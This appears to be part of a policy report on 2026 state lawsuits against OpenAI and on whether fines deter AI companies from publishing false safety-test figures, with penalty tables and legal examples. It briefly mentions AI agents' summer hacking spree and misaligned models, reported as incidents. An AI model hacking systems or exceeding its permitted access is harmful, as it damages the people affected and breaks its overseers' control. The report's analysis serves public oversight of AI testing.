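On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states are Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Most of the allegations concern harm to users, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. The states also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*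 (2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also said it was reviewing cases of misaligned models and had found nothing close to July's Hugging Face incident. No court is known to have ruled on the allegations.

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

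California sued OpenAI in November, less than seven weeks after the subpoena announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (quoted in CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). The lawsuit is the only one known to focus on how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026).

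The cover page of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One reason may be that the unfair competition law can bring larger penalties. It allows only up to $2,500 per violation, but a court can count violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement. At $2,500 each, 400 violations equal SB 53's $1 million, and a million violations would allow up to $2.5 billion. The unfair competition law also isn't limited to catastrophic risk.

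Joint action by many states can cost a company far more than any single fine in the table. Fortune reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to teenagers on its social networks, though that case did not concern AI safety tests.

### Does a fine outweigh the gain?

Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). That is about $3.75 million an hour, so SB 53's maximum fine equals 16 minutes of revenue. The FTC's daily penalty of $698 equals less than a second of revenue, and a full year of those penalties, about $255,000, equals four minutes.

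The EU's maximum fine depends heavily on timing because it is based on turnover in the preceding financial year. For a fine imposed in 2026, that year is 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller. It took in $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025, so if the second half was at least as good, 3% of the year's turnover is at least $70 million. A fine imposed in 2027 would be based on 2026 turnover. If Anthropic's revenue in the second half of 2026 merely matches the first, the maximum rises to about $977 million, so a fine imposed in January 2027 could be 14 times as large as one imposed in December 2026.

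In 1968, the economist Gary Becker argued that a rational offender compares the gain from an offense with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Nobody knows how often regulators would catch a false evaluation claim, so the table assumes 10%.

| Penalty for Anthropic | Maximum | Revenue time | Maximum × 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 16 minutes | $100,000 |
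| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 48 minutes | $300,000 |
| EU fine imposed in 2026 | At least $70 million | 19 hours | $7 million |
| EU fine imposed in 2027 | About $977 million | 11 days | $98 million |

Suppose that truthfully reporting 2.1% would delay a new model by three months, and that the delay would cost a company of Anthropic's size 1% of its revenue for that period, or about $81 million. A $1 million fine couldn't outweigh the money saved by reporting a false figure, even if the regulator caught every false claim. Of the four penalties, only the EU fine imposed in 2027 would outweigh it, and only if the Commission set the fine near the maximum.

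Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. Ofcom set TikTok's fine, before the discount, at about 11% of the maximum. If the Commission were equally lenient, its 2027 fine would be about $109 million, and it would have to catch about three out of four false claims to make lying unprofitable. Better detection would therefore matter at least as much as higher maximums, and using hashes and test logs is easier than passing a new law.

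The calculation leaves out some consequences a company fears. Customers may leave, investors may sue, and the Commission can take a model off the European market. Executives can also face prison, which, unlike a fine, they can't pass on to shareholders. An American court that convicts a company can fine it twice what it gained, here about $162 million, though prosecutors would have to prove both the lie and the gain.

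### Why a false claim is hard to prove

After a regulator detects a false claim, it must prove that the claim was false and, under some laws, that someone knew it was. If half of the detected cases fail for lack of proof, every figure in the table's last column falls by half.

Much of what companies publish about safety is too vague to be false. "We test our models rigorously" has no agreed meaning, and the states suing OpenAI will face the same problem with the word "adequate". In other cases experts disagree in good faith, for example about whether incomplete instructions count as help. A company can also present an opinion as a finding. If it writes that its tests "show an acceptable level of risk", the statement is as hard to disprove as an opinion in a share prospectus.

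| The company's statement | What could show it to be false | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| "Our safeguards are robust" | Almost nothing | The word is a matter of opinion |
| "Tests show an acceptable level of risk" | A memo in which the authors say the opposite | Reasonable experts disagree |
| "The model complied with 1% of harmful requests" | A recount under the company's own rules | Some answers are hard to grade |
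| Sworn answer: "We made 1,000 runs, including any we discarded, and graders marked 10 as harmful" | A log with 1,400 runs | Someone made a mistake |

Once the company has given a sworn answer, the dispute is mainly about whether the number it reported matches the log. The company can no longer argue about the meaning of "tested" or say that the discarded runs didn't count, because its answer covers them. It can still dispute whether anyone knew the number was false. Section 10 covers the official who swore to the report and anyone who willfully causes a false statement to appear in it, which could include the engineer who supplied the figure.

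American courts expect questioners to be precise. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account of his own. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction because the answer was literally true and the lawyer should have followed up.

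An AI company could do the same if the FTC asked whether any test exceeded the 2% limit. It could reply that its published test came in at 1%, which is true but hides the earlier result of 2.4%. FTC staff would have to notice that the company hadn't answered the question. The European Commission could fine the company for the same reply, because Article 101 covers incomplete and misleading answers.

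### Would companies say less?

Companies object that heavy penalties punish those that publish the most. No law forces Anthropic or OpenAI to publish a failure rate for a particular test, so if a wrong number can cost millions, a careful lawyer will leave it out, as lawyers do with share prospectuses. Penalties could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of test records and announced what it found. A company that expected a fine for each discovery might search less thoroughly.

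The objection that penalties discourage companies from speaking is strong when the penalties apply to voluntary statements, as SB 53's do. California softened the law with a good-faith exception, and so far it doesn't seem to have stopped anyone from speaking. It was already in force when Anthropic published its detailed accounts of the summer's incidents. But the maximum fine equals only 16 minutes of revenue, so this is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a heavy one.

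The objection that penalties encourage silence is much weaker when requests are compulsory, because a company can't avoid the risk of a penalty by saying nothing. X was penalized for not answering. A company can still answer as vaguely as the question allows.

Regulators can also reward companies that correct their own mistakes. Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with a statutory information request* (2023), a case page with a later update, explains that the fine would have been "significantly higher" if TikTok had not reported the error itself. TikTok still paid £1.875 million for an honest mistake that it had disclosed. If hiding the error had doubled the £2.5 million starting figure to £5 million, a company seeking only to minimise its expected fine would have disclosed the error only if it thought the chance of being found out was above 37.5%.

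A larger discount would change that calculation. A regulator could promise to waive the fine for a company that corrects an honest error within, say, ten days of noticing it, a deadline TikTok would have missed by 11 days. It could keep the heavy fines for companies that knew about an error and said nothing.
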